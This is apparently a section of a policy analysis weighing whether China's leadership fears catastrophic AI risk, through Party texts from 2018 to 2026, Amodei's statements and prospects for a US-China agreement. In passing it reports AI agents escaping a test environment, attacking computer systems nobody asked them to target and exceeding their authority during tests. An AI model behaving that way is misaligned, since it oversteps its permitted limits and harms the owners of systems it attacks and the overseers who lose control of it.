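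The other assurance concerned the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs in the South China Sea that several countries claim. China was building artificial islands there, and Xi, standing beside Obama, said China did not intend to militarise the Spratlys. Satellite images published by a CSIS project in December 2016 showed anti-aircraft guns on all seven reefs that China had built up. In 2018, American news organisations, citing intelligence assessments, reported that China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them.

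Chinese officials reply that these are defensive facilities on Chinese territory and that American naval patrols militarised the area. Xi's defenders can add that he stated an intention, not a binding commitment. The first defence strains the meaning of "militarise", since missiles are military whatever their purpose. The second is correct, but it supports the hawks' case, because most of what Chinese leaders have said about AI risk is no more binding.

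The Spratly case is the clearer breach and in some ways the more worrying one. Satellite images showed what China was doing, but it continued because nobody imposed a penalty large enough to stop it. Still, both assurances required China to give up an advantage over its rivals, and neither protected China from a danger it also faced. They are therefore good evidence of how Beijing would treat a limit it saw as a pure concession, but weaker evidence of how it would treat one its leaders thought they needed for their own safety.

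### How Amodei's position moved

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop without a way to enforce it. He proposed denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He thought this would slow China for a few years and give democracies time to build AI more carefully. He expected the delay to be temporary because China would eventually make its own chips.

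By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps, the last of which was for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible and with serious attention to verification. The News International quotes him as saying that worldwide pacing would "require cooperation with China". He gave two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He had become more afraid of AI for reasons unrelated to China, and he trusted Beijing no more than before.

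Under Amodei's conditions, democracies could slow down only by the size of their lead, so a six-month lead would allow at most six months of extra caution. He still asked Washington to refuse China advanced chips and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). According to 观察者网, he admitted in a CBS interview that he did not know whether a common speed limit was possible but thought it worth trying. He also told CBS that he had "a hawkish position on China" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

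Beijing's hostile reply to this plan is weak evidence that China's leaders do not care about the danger, though hawks can present it as proof. Amodei was asking China to accept slower AI development and remain behind, which even a government terrified of AI might have refused. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by The News International, thinks Amodei and the Chinese government have more common ground than people assume. China also published a new edition of its own risk framework in the same month.

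Amodei has not moved much further since. In November he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but welcomed the new hotline for reporting AI incidents to China (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would support a pause only if it was global and verifiable and included China. The two statements are compatible if he doubts that anyone can meet the condition.

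### What hawks concede

Few of these writers reject cooperation outright. China Media Project calls it "a must" and accepts that some Chinese scientists seem sincere, but doubts they can influence the government. Amodei says he has no hostility towards China in particular. He lists democratic governments and AI companies among the other actors that could abuse AI, so he wants firm limits on how democracies use it. That risk of abuse weakens the assumption that an American victory would be safe.

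Hawks also tend to see a lead as a way to get an agreement. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Aschenbrenner had gone further, suggesting that Washington offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win, because Beijing would then have no better option. His plan depends on Chinese leaders accepting defeat calmly and trusting Washington to keep its side of the bargain. If they mistrust Washington, as one version of the hawks' case holds, they would have little reason to do either.

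## Party ideology and the view that Beijing mainly fears other risks

Many China specialists think that Chinese leaders treat AI as an industrial technology and worry most about social unrest, dependence on foreign technology and attacks that use American models. On this third reading, the leaders are not deeply afraid of rogue AI and are not pretending to be.

Matt Sheehan was contrasting the two countries' stories about AI when he told Thompson that Americans, unlike China's leaders, interpret every development in terms of AGI. By his account, Xi sees AI as something that can improve a huge number of industries. China's biggest recent AI policy, "AI+", is a plan to add AI to manufacturing, scientific research and much else. Sheehan says that Americans who worry about safety were drawn to their conclusion long ago and China's leaders were not, but he does not say the Americans are wrong.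 Although China's leaders treat AI as an industrial technology, he thinks it is now the technology they care about most.

In *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School traces the Party's view of AI to its history. Since Deng Xiaoping, the Party has regarded technology as a "productive force" that made China rich and strong. It also learned from the Soviet collapse and the 1989 protests to look for social grievances before they became political. Bequelin thinks the Party therefore sees AI as a tool whose social effects it is responsible for, rather than as an uncontrollable force. A government with that view would worry first about who might use AI against it.

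The third reading resembles the hawks' argument that other priorities outrank safety, but that argument implies that China's leaders have weighed the danger and put growth first. If the specialists are right, most of the leaders have never weighed it seriously, so their priorities could still change.

### The security minister's list

The best single document for this reading is State Security Minister Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September 2026, which appeared in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, sets out his six risks in order:

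| Risk | What Chen describes |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces mass-produce fake video, rumours and automated posts |
| Cyberattack | AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale, which puts critical infrastructure at risk |
| Espionage | Foreign agencies mine Chinese data, and Chinese users give secrets to foreign AI products |
| Technological monopoly | Other countries use export controls and closed models to hold China back |
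| Social governance | Algorithms amplify bias, and laws cannot keep up |
| Warfare | AI takes a leading role in combat, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

Loss of control is not among the six. Five are mainly about what enemies or rivals might do with AI, or withhold from China. Under cyberattack, Chen says two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a new stage in which AI fights AI. Catherine Thorbecke notes in The Straits Times that the essay does not mention human extinction, although it appeared just after a week in which American AI companies had talked about almost nothing else.

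However, Chen's job is to catch spies and protect the Party's rule, so his list would probably feature spies and subversion whatever his colleagues thought. The Cyberspace Administration, which published his essay, includes loss of control in its own risk framework. The essay is therefore good evidence of how the security services rank the dangers, but weaker evidence of how Xi ranks them. The services' ranking still matters for an agreement because they would presumably have a say in whether foreign inspectors could enter Chinese data centres.

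Chen's remedies include security reviews, new laws and a platform to monitor AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wants more research into computing chips and software. In Party doctrine, building more AI is consistent with addressing its risks, though this may seem odd to a reader who thinks of AI safety as restraint.

### How one doctrine supports both caution and speed

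The phrase Chinese officials use most often on this subject is "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). The official English text of 中国网信网's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asks countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". Cowhig's (2026) translation of Chen's essay, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". These formulas differ slightly, since a baseline is a minimum that must always hold, while equal emphasis allows some trade-off between development and security. Neither specifies how much growth Beijing would give up for how much safety.

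"Security" here has the broad meaning Xi gave it in 2014 with his comprehensive national security concept, which Chen also invokes. The concept covers the economy, culture, technology, the environment and other fields as well as defence, and its foundation is political security, meaning the Party's hold on power. *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (人民日报, 2026), an article in the Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, calls AI a key variable in national security. The concept is so broad that technological backwardness counts as a security threat.

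Xi introduced the term "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力) in 2023 for growth that comes from advanced technology instead of more labour and investment. In Marxist theory, the productive forces, which include tools and skills, drive historical change. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, by Tsinghua University's AI governance institute and Alibaba, describes AI as an important engine of these new forces. The Party explains its own success through this theory, so halting AI would conflict with its ideology as well as sacrifice economic growth.

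This doctrine is consistent with both caution and speed. A cautious official can reason that strict limits protect development, because an AI system that escaped control would damage public order and the economy, while an official who wants to speed up can reason that falling behind would leave the country dependent on its rivals and open to attack, which makes rapid development a security measure.

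A single article sometimes uses the same AI accident both to argue for more control and to promote Chinese AI. In August 2026 *People's Daily* published a commentary by Meng Fanzhe (2026), *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, which compares AI to a horse that must run both fast and steadily. Meng discusses an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of an open-source AI platform. He takes it as proof that governance has fallen behind technology and calls for safety rules at every stage from research to use. He also reports that the platform's engineers could not use closed models to analyse the attack, because the models' safeguards blocked the work, so they finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. Meng concludes that open models like China's make the world safer.

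Observers can therefore infer almost nothing about Beijing's intentions from the slogan alone. A leader about to restrain Chinese labs would be about as likely to use it as one about to give them more chips. Observers would learn far more from a decision to delay a particular model, or to release it despite a failed test.

### Two meanings of "controllable"

The word "controllable" (可控) is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that humans control an AI system, as in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (新华社, 2026), a Xinhua commentary on Xi's Shanghai speech that links the word to his call for AI to remain under human control. It can also mean that foreigners do not control the technology. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 to build "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控) AI hardware and software. "Autonomous and controllable" is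 the standard phrase for technology that no foreign government can cut off.

An American model that always obeyed its users would be under human control, but a Chinese ministry that used it would depend on a company that takes orders from Washington. A model that a Chinese company trained on Chinese chips would remove that dependence but might still escape its operators' control. The two aims can also conflict, since a government worried about human control might delay a powerful model that one worried about dependence would want sooner.

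The phrase "secure and controllable" (安全可控) is especially easy to misread. Chinese bank regulators used it in 2014 in rules on computer equipment, and foreign suppliers complained that the rules were meant to replace them with Chinese companies. Xi used the same phrase in Shanghai in 2026, but he also spoke of preventing loss of control. Without such a statement, the phrase could equally reflect a plan to replace Nvidia's chips or a fear of rogue AI.

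### Whether China is pursuing AGI

The third reading depends on the leaders not expecting AGI soon, or at least not organising policy around it. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian suggests that anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously should first decide what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China". She examined "Way to AGI", a Chinese online guide run by a community that claims eight million members. Most of it was about making money from AI products, and only two of its hundreds of documents discussed AGI as a concept.

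Official documents are also hard to interpret because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean general-purpose AI as well. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks it was safe to read the term that way in 2017 but no longer is. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promised to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The plan covers general-purpose large models separately, so the term must mean something else there. But the plan's executive summary did not mention AGI, and the government's AI agenda for 2026 still prioritized putting AI to use. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

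Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, had argued the opposite in October 2025, that AGI had become a top state priority and that using AI throughout the economy was part of the same strategy. In his account, wide use would bring growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research would give China general intelligence under its own control. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city founded in 2020 with support from two national ministries, to Beijing's 2023 measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and to a similar programme in Shanghai.

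The Beijing institute is Johnson's best evidence, because its purpose is to build agents with core human mental abilities, which "general-purpose AI" describes poorly. He was also writing five months before AGI appeared in the Five-Year Plan, which supports his view that higher levels of the state were adopting the goal. Much of his other evidence is weaker. He counts a competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of "general artificial intelligence", but the competition, which more than 120 businesses entered, was probably about using existing models. He acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 remarks, but thinks they presupposed it. He also treats a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is certain as evidence of the Party-state's views. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the Chinese state funds AGI research as one of several bets and sets most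 of its targets for the use of AI.

Some Chinese companies are much more committed. In July 2026, a transcript leaked of a May meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. According to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li and Wen, 2026), he told them that DeepSeek works only on the main route to AGI and that its products are by-products. An institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed to the reporters that the content was genuine. But DeepSeek had not confirmed it and nobody had published the recording, as *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (Yao, 2026) points out, so the exact wording is less certain than the general message.

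Liang described the route as a staircase, according to elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). Models had learned to reason step by step and were now learning to carry out tasks as agents. Next they would need to keep learning after training. After that he expected a "gradual singularity", in which models could do everything people can, including developing better AI. Robots would come last. He also put China 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with DeepSeek trying to catch up on a twentieth of the computing power, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

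Qian found that many other Chinese researchers expect a different order from Liang's, with AGI coming through robotics. Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Z.ai, describes a loop in which a model acts on the physical world through a robot and learns from the result. Several leading scientists, including Andrew Yao, also think AI needs a body to understand the world. This path would be slower than the American idea of software that rapidly rewrites itself. It also suits a country with many robot factories and few advanced chips, and Qian suspects that the chip shortage helped to shape the theory. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes Chinese developers' different direction partly to constraints on the industry.

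A leader who expects AGI to come through robots has a reason to feel calm, since robots take years to build and are easy to see, but Chinese labs could get close to the systems that worry Americans before the country's leaders have decided whether to worry too. Qian thinks two Chinese labs were in practice attempting recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, though neither used the Chinese term for it. Qian reports that MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai said its system, which it called a "self-evolving closed loop", had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and presented the work as a contribution to AI adoption.

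### What an agreement could cover

If Chinese leaders are mostly indifferent to catastrophic risk, persuasion looks more promising than it does on the hawks' reading. Duff's *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on superintelligence, including Aschenbrenner's and one of Amodei's. Duff found that 85% took no position on the essays and that most left out the US-China rivalry. He concludes that the state has no settled line on superintelligence, which leaves room for Western ideas to reach officials through journalists and academics. That is plausible, but censors may have left the subject alone because they thought it unimportant, and a neutral summary does not show that its author was convinced.

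Persuasion could also backfire, because it is hard to convince a government that superintelligence might destroy it without also convincing it that the technology would be enormously powerful. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House whom Qian quotes, was relieved in December 2025 that China did not seem AGI-pilled, because he thought a late convert might take dangerous steps to catch up. Advocates who want to frighten Beijing have to hope that it recognizes the danger at least as quickly as it sees what it could gain.

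An accident might make the danger clearer. In October 2026, after several incidents in which Western models had attacked real computer systems during tests, Xinhua carried an article by Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank. Hu wrote that the incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control, but she reported that some frontier models had exceeded their authority and attacked real systems when her institute reproduced the tests. She called for independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, a system for reporting incidents, and joint testing with other countries. Her concern is more specific than any in Chen's essay, which suggests that incidents do influence Chinese experts. Yet Hu begins her recommendations with the need to coordinate development and security, and none of them would slow the development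 of more capable models.

The effect of an accident would depend on whose system caused it. When an American model escapes, Chinese officials can treat it as an American failure. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagined Trump asking Xi to slow down and Xi replying that if Trump feared losing control of his AI, he should do something about it. If an American model damaged a Chinese power grid, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack and speed up its own programme. A Chinese model that escaped from its lab would be the hardest to blame on anyone else, and so most likely to make leaders fear the technology itself.

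Without such a shock, the two governments could still discuss the dangers that Beijing already takes seriously. Cyberattack is the obvious candidate, because Chen ranks it second and American officials fear it too. But Chen's examples are American models, and he worries about foreign governments as well as criminals. Neither government is likely to give up tools that help it spy on the other. That leaves attacks by criminals and terrorists, which Xiao Qian also considers the most promising subject. An agreement on such attacks would not limit how fast either government could train more powerful systems.

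## What Party statements say about AI risk, 2018 to 2026

Advocates, hawks and the specialists who agree with neither rely heavily on the same five texts: two readouts of Politburo study sessions, a Central Committee decision, a speech by Xi to an international audience and a signed journal essay. The texts differ in rank and audience, so a change in wording between them may reflect the kind of text as well as a change in the leadership's views.

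| Date | Text | Wording on risk | Place in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Study session readout | Guard against potential risks; keep AI secure, reliable and controllable | Near the end |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum Decision | Set up a system to supervise AI safety | National security part, under public safety |
| April 2025 | Study session readout | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Fifth of six paragraphs on Xi's remarks |
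| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference (WAIC) | Keep AI always under human control | Second of four points |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* essay | AI may come to threaten human survival | End of a list of cross-border risks |

### The 2018 study session

The Politburo first studied AI on 31 October 2018, with a lecture by Gao Wen of Peking University. Most of Xi's remarks were about catching up in basic research and using AI in industry and public services. He also asked officials to assess and prevent potential dangers, protect the public and national security, and keep the technology secure, reliable and controllable. He wanted research into AI's legal, ethical and social problems.

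The 2018 readout mentions no particular danger, which is unsurprising because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, the model that first drew wide attention to machine-written text. The later texts look striking partly because the 2018 readout is so vague.

### AI safety among disasters and biosecurity

The Third Plenum Decision contains more than 300 reforms, and AI appears in three parts of it. The economic part lists AI among the strategic industries for the state to develop. In a passage on managing the internet, the Central Committee calls for better ways to develop and manage generative AI. In the part on national security, it calls for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", in China Media Project's translation. China Media Project traces this idea to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. China addressed that initiative to other governments, while the Central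 Committee wrote the Decision as instructions to its own officials.

The phrase appears in a paragraph on public safety that also covers natural disasters, industrial accidents, food and drugs, and biosecurity. The same sentence mentions cybersecurity. The Committee dealt with generative AI and online content elsewhere, so it probably did not intend this system mainly for policing political speech, which is often unclear from the word *anquan* alone.

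The placement is weaker evidence on whether the leadership fears catastrophe. Advocates can point out that the Committee put AI beside epidemics and earthquakes, which kill people in very large numbers, but hawks can point out just as accurately that it also put AI beside unsafe food. The state handles all these subjects by inspecting, setting standards, punishing those responsible for accidents and preparing for emergencies. It does not close the drug industry just because some drugs are dangerous. Officials who think of AI in this way might well want tests before release, but they would not necessarily want a halt.

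The Party's official study guide to the Decision uses stronger language. *The Economist* reported in August 2024 that the guide told officials to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". The guide also said that AI would determine the fate of all mankind and so must always be controllable, and it called for regulators to act before harm occurred. Xi reportedly edited it himself. The guide ranks below the Decision, and abandoning "uninhibited" growth still leaves plenty of room for growth that is only slightly more restrained. But the Party wrote the guide for officials who had to study the Decision, so it is hard to dismiss as messaging for foreigners.

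The system was slow to appear. Nine months after the plenum, an anonymous ChinaTalk contributor wrote that the call for it had "yet to bear any substantive fruit".

### Rival readings of the 2025 session

At the second study session, on 25 April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities. He called for laws, ethical rules and systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", according to the translation in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). His stated aim was to "win superiority in the field of AI", and the readout has four paragraphs on AI's strategic importance, chips and basic research, data and industry, and money and talent before the one on risk.

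Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, gave most weight to the passage on chips and software. He thought Chinese leaders probably regarded falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and summed up the session as "game on for AI supremacy". Scott Singer gave most weight to the paragraph on risk and thought the language on safety was newly direct.

These readings are compatible, because a leader who thinks a technology is dangerous may want all the more to control it. But an agreement to limit AI would have to restrict the computing power and research that Xi was telling officials to expand, so the passage Triolo stressed matters more for judging whether Beijing would accept limits.

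Helen Toner, who saw mostly continuity, thought the choice of lecturer fitted the readout, which did not mention recent developments in AI. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is an expert in computer vision and has rarely discussed large models in public, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

The ChinaTalk contributor drew a more hopeful conclusion from the lecturers. Zheng had said that technology had sometimes caused disasters for humanity, and Gao, the 2018 lecturer, had co-written a paper on the security risks of AGI. The contributor therefore compared Xi's chosen experts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneers who warn about catastrophe, and contrasted them with Yann LeCun, another pioneer, who plays down the danger. This comparison relies on limited evidence about two men. Many engineers would agree with Zheng's remark, and Gao's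 paper came out in 2021, after his lecture, so it cannot be why the Party chose him.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a position between Singer and Toner. They noted that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", and that documents of this rank usually contain only a sentence or two on safety, while this one had a whole paragraph. But they thought Xi had put more emphasis on existing priorities without changing the direction of policy. Because he had not described a scenario, they considered it plausible but unconfirmed that the session had covered the most advanced systems.

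Singer expected regulatory action soon, but Wagner and Zhou doubted that Xi's words would speed it up, because the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans. If they were right, a new rule issued after April 2025 would not necessarily be a result of the session.

The source of the words on monitoring, warning and emergency response is also unclear. The ChinaTalk contributor thought they echoed a document that China's new AI safety association had circulated at the Paris AI summit that February. That document proposed warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in Chinese ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the National Emergency Response Plan, which the government had revised in February 2025.

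If Xi took the idea from the Paris document, he was borrowing from people who worry about extinction. But he may have taken it from the emergency plan and been applying to AI the procedures China already uses for floods and epidemics. The second explanation is simpler and fits the Third Plenum's placement of AI safety. If it is right, the most specific phrase in the readout is weak evidence of which dangers Xi had in mind.

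Another contributor to the forum, Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, challenged the idea that the Party would never allow an AI it could not control. She thought Chinese policymakers tacitly supported AGI, provided it was useful to the economy and had basic safety mechanisms. Tegmark's argument depends on the Party's interest in control, but if Costigan is right, that interest would lead the Party to demand safeguards well before it considered a ban.

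The timing suggests that the Politburo does not react quickly to advances in AI. The 2018 session came about two and a half years after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the 2025 session came about two and a half years after ChatGPT. Two cases are weak evidence, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek a few months earlier could well explain the timing of the second. Still, leaders who study AI that long after a breakthrough could easily be responding to outdated systems.

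### The dispute over "international public good"

Xi ended his remarks in April 2025 by saying that AI could be an "international public good" that benefits humanity. Singer saw this as evidence that ideas from the international safety movement had reached Xi. Singer traced the phrase to the Venice statement of September 2024, in which Chinese and Western scientists called AI safety a global public good.

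Economists call something a "public good" if one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others and it is hard to make anyone pay for it, as with clean air. AI safety partly fits this description, because people everywhere would benefit if one country prevented a disaster. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, which gives governments a reason to share it.

The ChinaTalk contributor pointed out that the scientists had called *safety* a public good, whereas Xi applied the term to AI itself. The rest of Xi's paragraph is about helping poorer countries build technological capacity and aligning standards, so the natural reading is that China wants its AI to spread and rules that make this easier. Such rules might have nothing to do with preventing a catastrophe.

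Xinhua's English translation made the two ideas look more alike than they were. Xi used the word for "international" (国际), but Xinhua wrote "global" (全球), the word in the Venice statement. The contributor thought the difference mattered because "global" treats the world as a whole, while "international" describes dealings between countries, some of which may get better terms than others. One adjective may not support so fine a distinction. The change of subject from safety to AI is much harder to dismiss, and it leaves Singer's argument weak on this point. Xi may well have picked up the phrase from Chinese scholars who worry about catastrophe, but he used it to promote AI.

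### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi made four points, on openness and innovation, risk and control, exchange between civilisations, and global governance. Risk had moved up from near the end to second place, although diplomatic speeches do not list points in order of priority.

The more important change was the call for AI to always remain under human control. The 2018 and 2025 readouts used only the word "controllable", which can also mean independent of foreign technology. The new wording rules out that meaning.

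The same part of the speech probably contained a complaint about the United States. Two later *Qiushi* texts that explain the speech, a website commentary of 24 July and the November essay, share a long stretch of identical wording. Both call for laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, then oppose countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. The shared wording probably comes from Xi's speech. If so, he combined a warning about losing control of AI with an objection to the kind of reasoning that Washington uses to justify its chip controls.

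The July commentary shows how the Party's writers could use the speech within a week. In it, Zhong Yan discusses how OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, and likens them to a student who climbs out of an exam hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that covers the planet in paper clips because it has no other goal. Zhong also cites Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, gives LeCun's objection, and concludes that more and more people regard the risk as real.

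An American safety researcher could have written most of the text up to this point. Zhong then blames the accident on America's preference for letting markets guide AI, criticises European regulation as bad for innovation, and insists that refusing to develop AI is never the answer. Zhong seems to have understood the argument for catastrophic risk quite well and concluded that China's approach is better.

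### The *Qiushi* essay, read closely

Qing Yuan's essay "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance" (title translated), published in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, has three parts, on the challenges, the failings of current arrangements and the remedies. The warning about human survival is in the first part, in a list of dangers that cross borders. It comes after forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake.

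Qing Yuan puts the warning last and introduces it with a phrase meaning "even more alarming" (更令人警惕的是), which presents it as the most serious item. The claims that follow become progressively less certain. Qing Yuan states as fact that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan then writes that during an intelligence explosion, AI "may" (有可能) develop goals at odds with human expectations, and major risks that threaten human survival "may even" (甚至可能) appear.

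Some of the dispute has been about whether "intelligence explosion" is the right translation. The term refers to AI that improves itself so fast that it soon becomes far more capable than people, and its usual Chinese equivalent is 智能爆炸. Qing Yuan wrote 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take more loosely as "intelligence burst", according to jacquesthibs. The looser translation changes little, because Qing Yuan says elsewhere in the essay that advanced AI agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution. Under either translation, the danger in the disputed sentence comes from goals that people did not intend, which is recognisably the alignment problem.

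Qing Yuan adds that no single country can manage these dangers. If senior officials agree, they should be less confident that China could deal with a rogue system by switching it off and cutting the internet.

However, the proposed remedies are mild compared with the warning. Qing Yuan wants governments to give industry reasonable room to experiment and to let each country regulate AI in its own way. The essay calls for red lines but does not say where they should be. It blames "certain countries" for repeated export controls, and says the resulting mistrust has held back cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Because a broad consensus is unlikely soon, Qing Yuan would begin with subjects of "low sensitivity", such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief.

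A hawk can fairly ask why someone who thought human survival was at stake would start with the weather, and can suspect that the warning is meant to make the complaint about export controls sound more urgent. An advocate can reply that rivals often start with easy subjects, and that Qing Yuan says mistrust has obstructed joint risk assessment, which implies that Qing Yuan wants it.

The hawk's argument is stronger on limits, because the essay proposes none that would slow Chinese AI. But Chinese officials had complained about export controls for years without mentioning human survival, so anyone who reads the warning as purely tactical has to explain why the journal added it now. The warning might have been meant to appeal to foreigners who were already frightened, though a Chinese-language theory journal is an odd place to do that.

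### Who Qing Yuan is

It is unclear who Qing Yuan (青原) is, which affects how much weight the essay deserves. *Qiushi* normally gives an official's post when he writes for it, but it prints this name without a title or employer, so Qing Yuan may well be a pen name.

Party bodies often publish through writing teams that sign with what looks like a person's name. Tsai and Kao (2013) collected the names of more than 20 such teams in *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda*. Many are puns that insiders can decode. "Ren Zhongping", for example, sounds like an abbreviation of "*People's Daily* important commentary". *Qiushi* has long used "Qiu Shi" (秋石), which sounds like the journal's title but uses different characters.

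"Qing Yuan" contains no such obvious clue, and guessing from how a name sounds is risky. Tsai and Kao identify a "Zhong Yan" (仲言) as the arts team of *People's Daily*, but the Zhong Yan who wrote the July commentary on runaway AI uses a different first character (钟言). If Qing Yuan is a team, the essay presumably gives the view of some Party body. If not, it may give the view of one scholar trusted by the editors. Either way, the editors of the Central Committee's journal thought the warning acceptable, but there is no sign that the Politburo approved it.

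Sheehan judges this to be the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. That holds up on either view, because it concerns only the wording and where it appeared. Sceptics cited by jacquesthibs reply that the essay may express the journal's own view, without any shift in policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. Both points are sound, but they answer a broader claim than Sheehan's. The essay makes it harder to argue that catastrophic risk is only a Western concern that the Party ignores, but it adds little evidence on whether Beijing would accept limits.

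The journal repeated the warning on 27 November in a digest of the essay on its website, so it did not treat the sentence as a slip. The digest left out the remedies and the passage on export controls. The editors may have wanted to promote the alarming part, or they may simply have wanted a shorter article about problems, since the digest reprints almost the whole section on challenges.

Other official texts that autumn were calmer. In September, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) summarised the state security minister's six main risks, which included a threat to the political regime but not to human survival. In October, Hu Naying's article for Xinhua advised readers to keep recent incidents in proportion, because some of the tests had run without the safeguards of public products and apparent deception by a model did not prove human-like intent.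 She still wanted regulators to act before the risks spread widely. When officials all use the same words, they are probably following an instruction. Here they described the danger in different ways, so the leadership had probably not yet settled on an official line about how serious it was.

### What the sequence can show

Party statements on AI risk have become more specific. In 2018 Xi spoke of potential risks in general. By 2025 he was asking for particular kinds of preparation, and in 2026 he insisted on human control. Four months later, *Qiushi* described how AI might come to threaten human survival. A government with no interest in the subject would have had little reason to go beyond the 2018 wording.

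Ideas about AI risk also seem to be moving from experts to officials. In February 2025, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argued in a journal run by *People's Daily* that existential risks from AI belonged on national security agendas, according to AI Safety in China. Twenty-one months later, a similar fear appeared in the Central Committee's journal. Nothing shows that Lu's article caused this, but we would expect such a sequence if experts were gradually persuading officials.

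However, the technology changed over the same years. In 2018, no AI system had yet broken out of a test and attacked another company's servers. After that happened, any competent government would have written more specifically about AI, even one that cared mostly about growth. Part of the trend therefore shows only that Chinese officials keep up with AI developments.

The most alarming words are in the least authoritative of the five texts, while the Decision, which the Central Committee adopted collectively, has a single clause on the subject. The fairest comparison is between the two study sessions, because they are the same kind of document from the same leader. The discussion of risk expanded moderately between them, from a brief request to a full paragraph that still names no scenario.

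A repeated formula is much weaker evidence of sincere concern than a new one. Suppose, with invented figures, that Xi's 2025 call for monitoring, warning and emergency response raises an observer's estimate of the probability that the concern is sincere from 40% to 50%. If the observer then counted the same formula in the July commentary and the November essay as two more signs of equal strength, the estimate would rise to 69%, which is more than the repetition justifies.

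The estimate should stay near 50%, because Party writers would repeat the formula almost automatically once Xi had used it. But nobody had to copy the sentence about human survival from the speech, so it should count as a separate observation, though only once, since the digest merely reprinted it.

Together, the five texts are fairly good evidence that the Party now regards loss of control as a legitimate concern, and weaker evidence that its leaders rank the danger high. They provide almost no evidence about whether those leaders would accept restraint, since none of the texts proposes that China slow the development of more capable AI.

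## Chinese safety rules and company commitments

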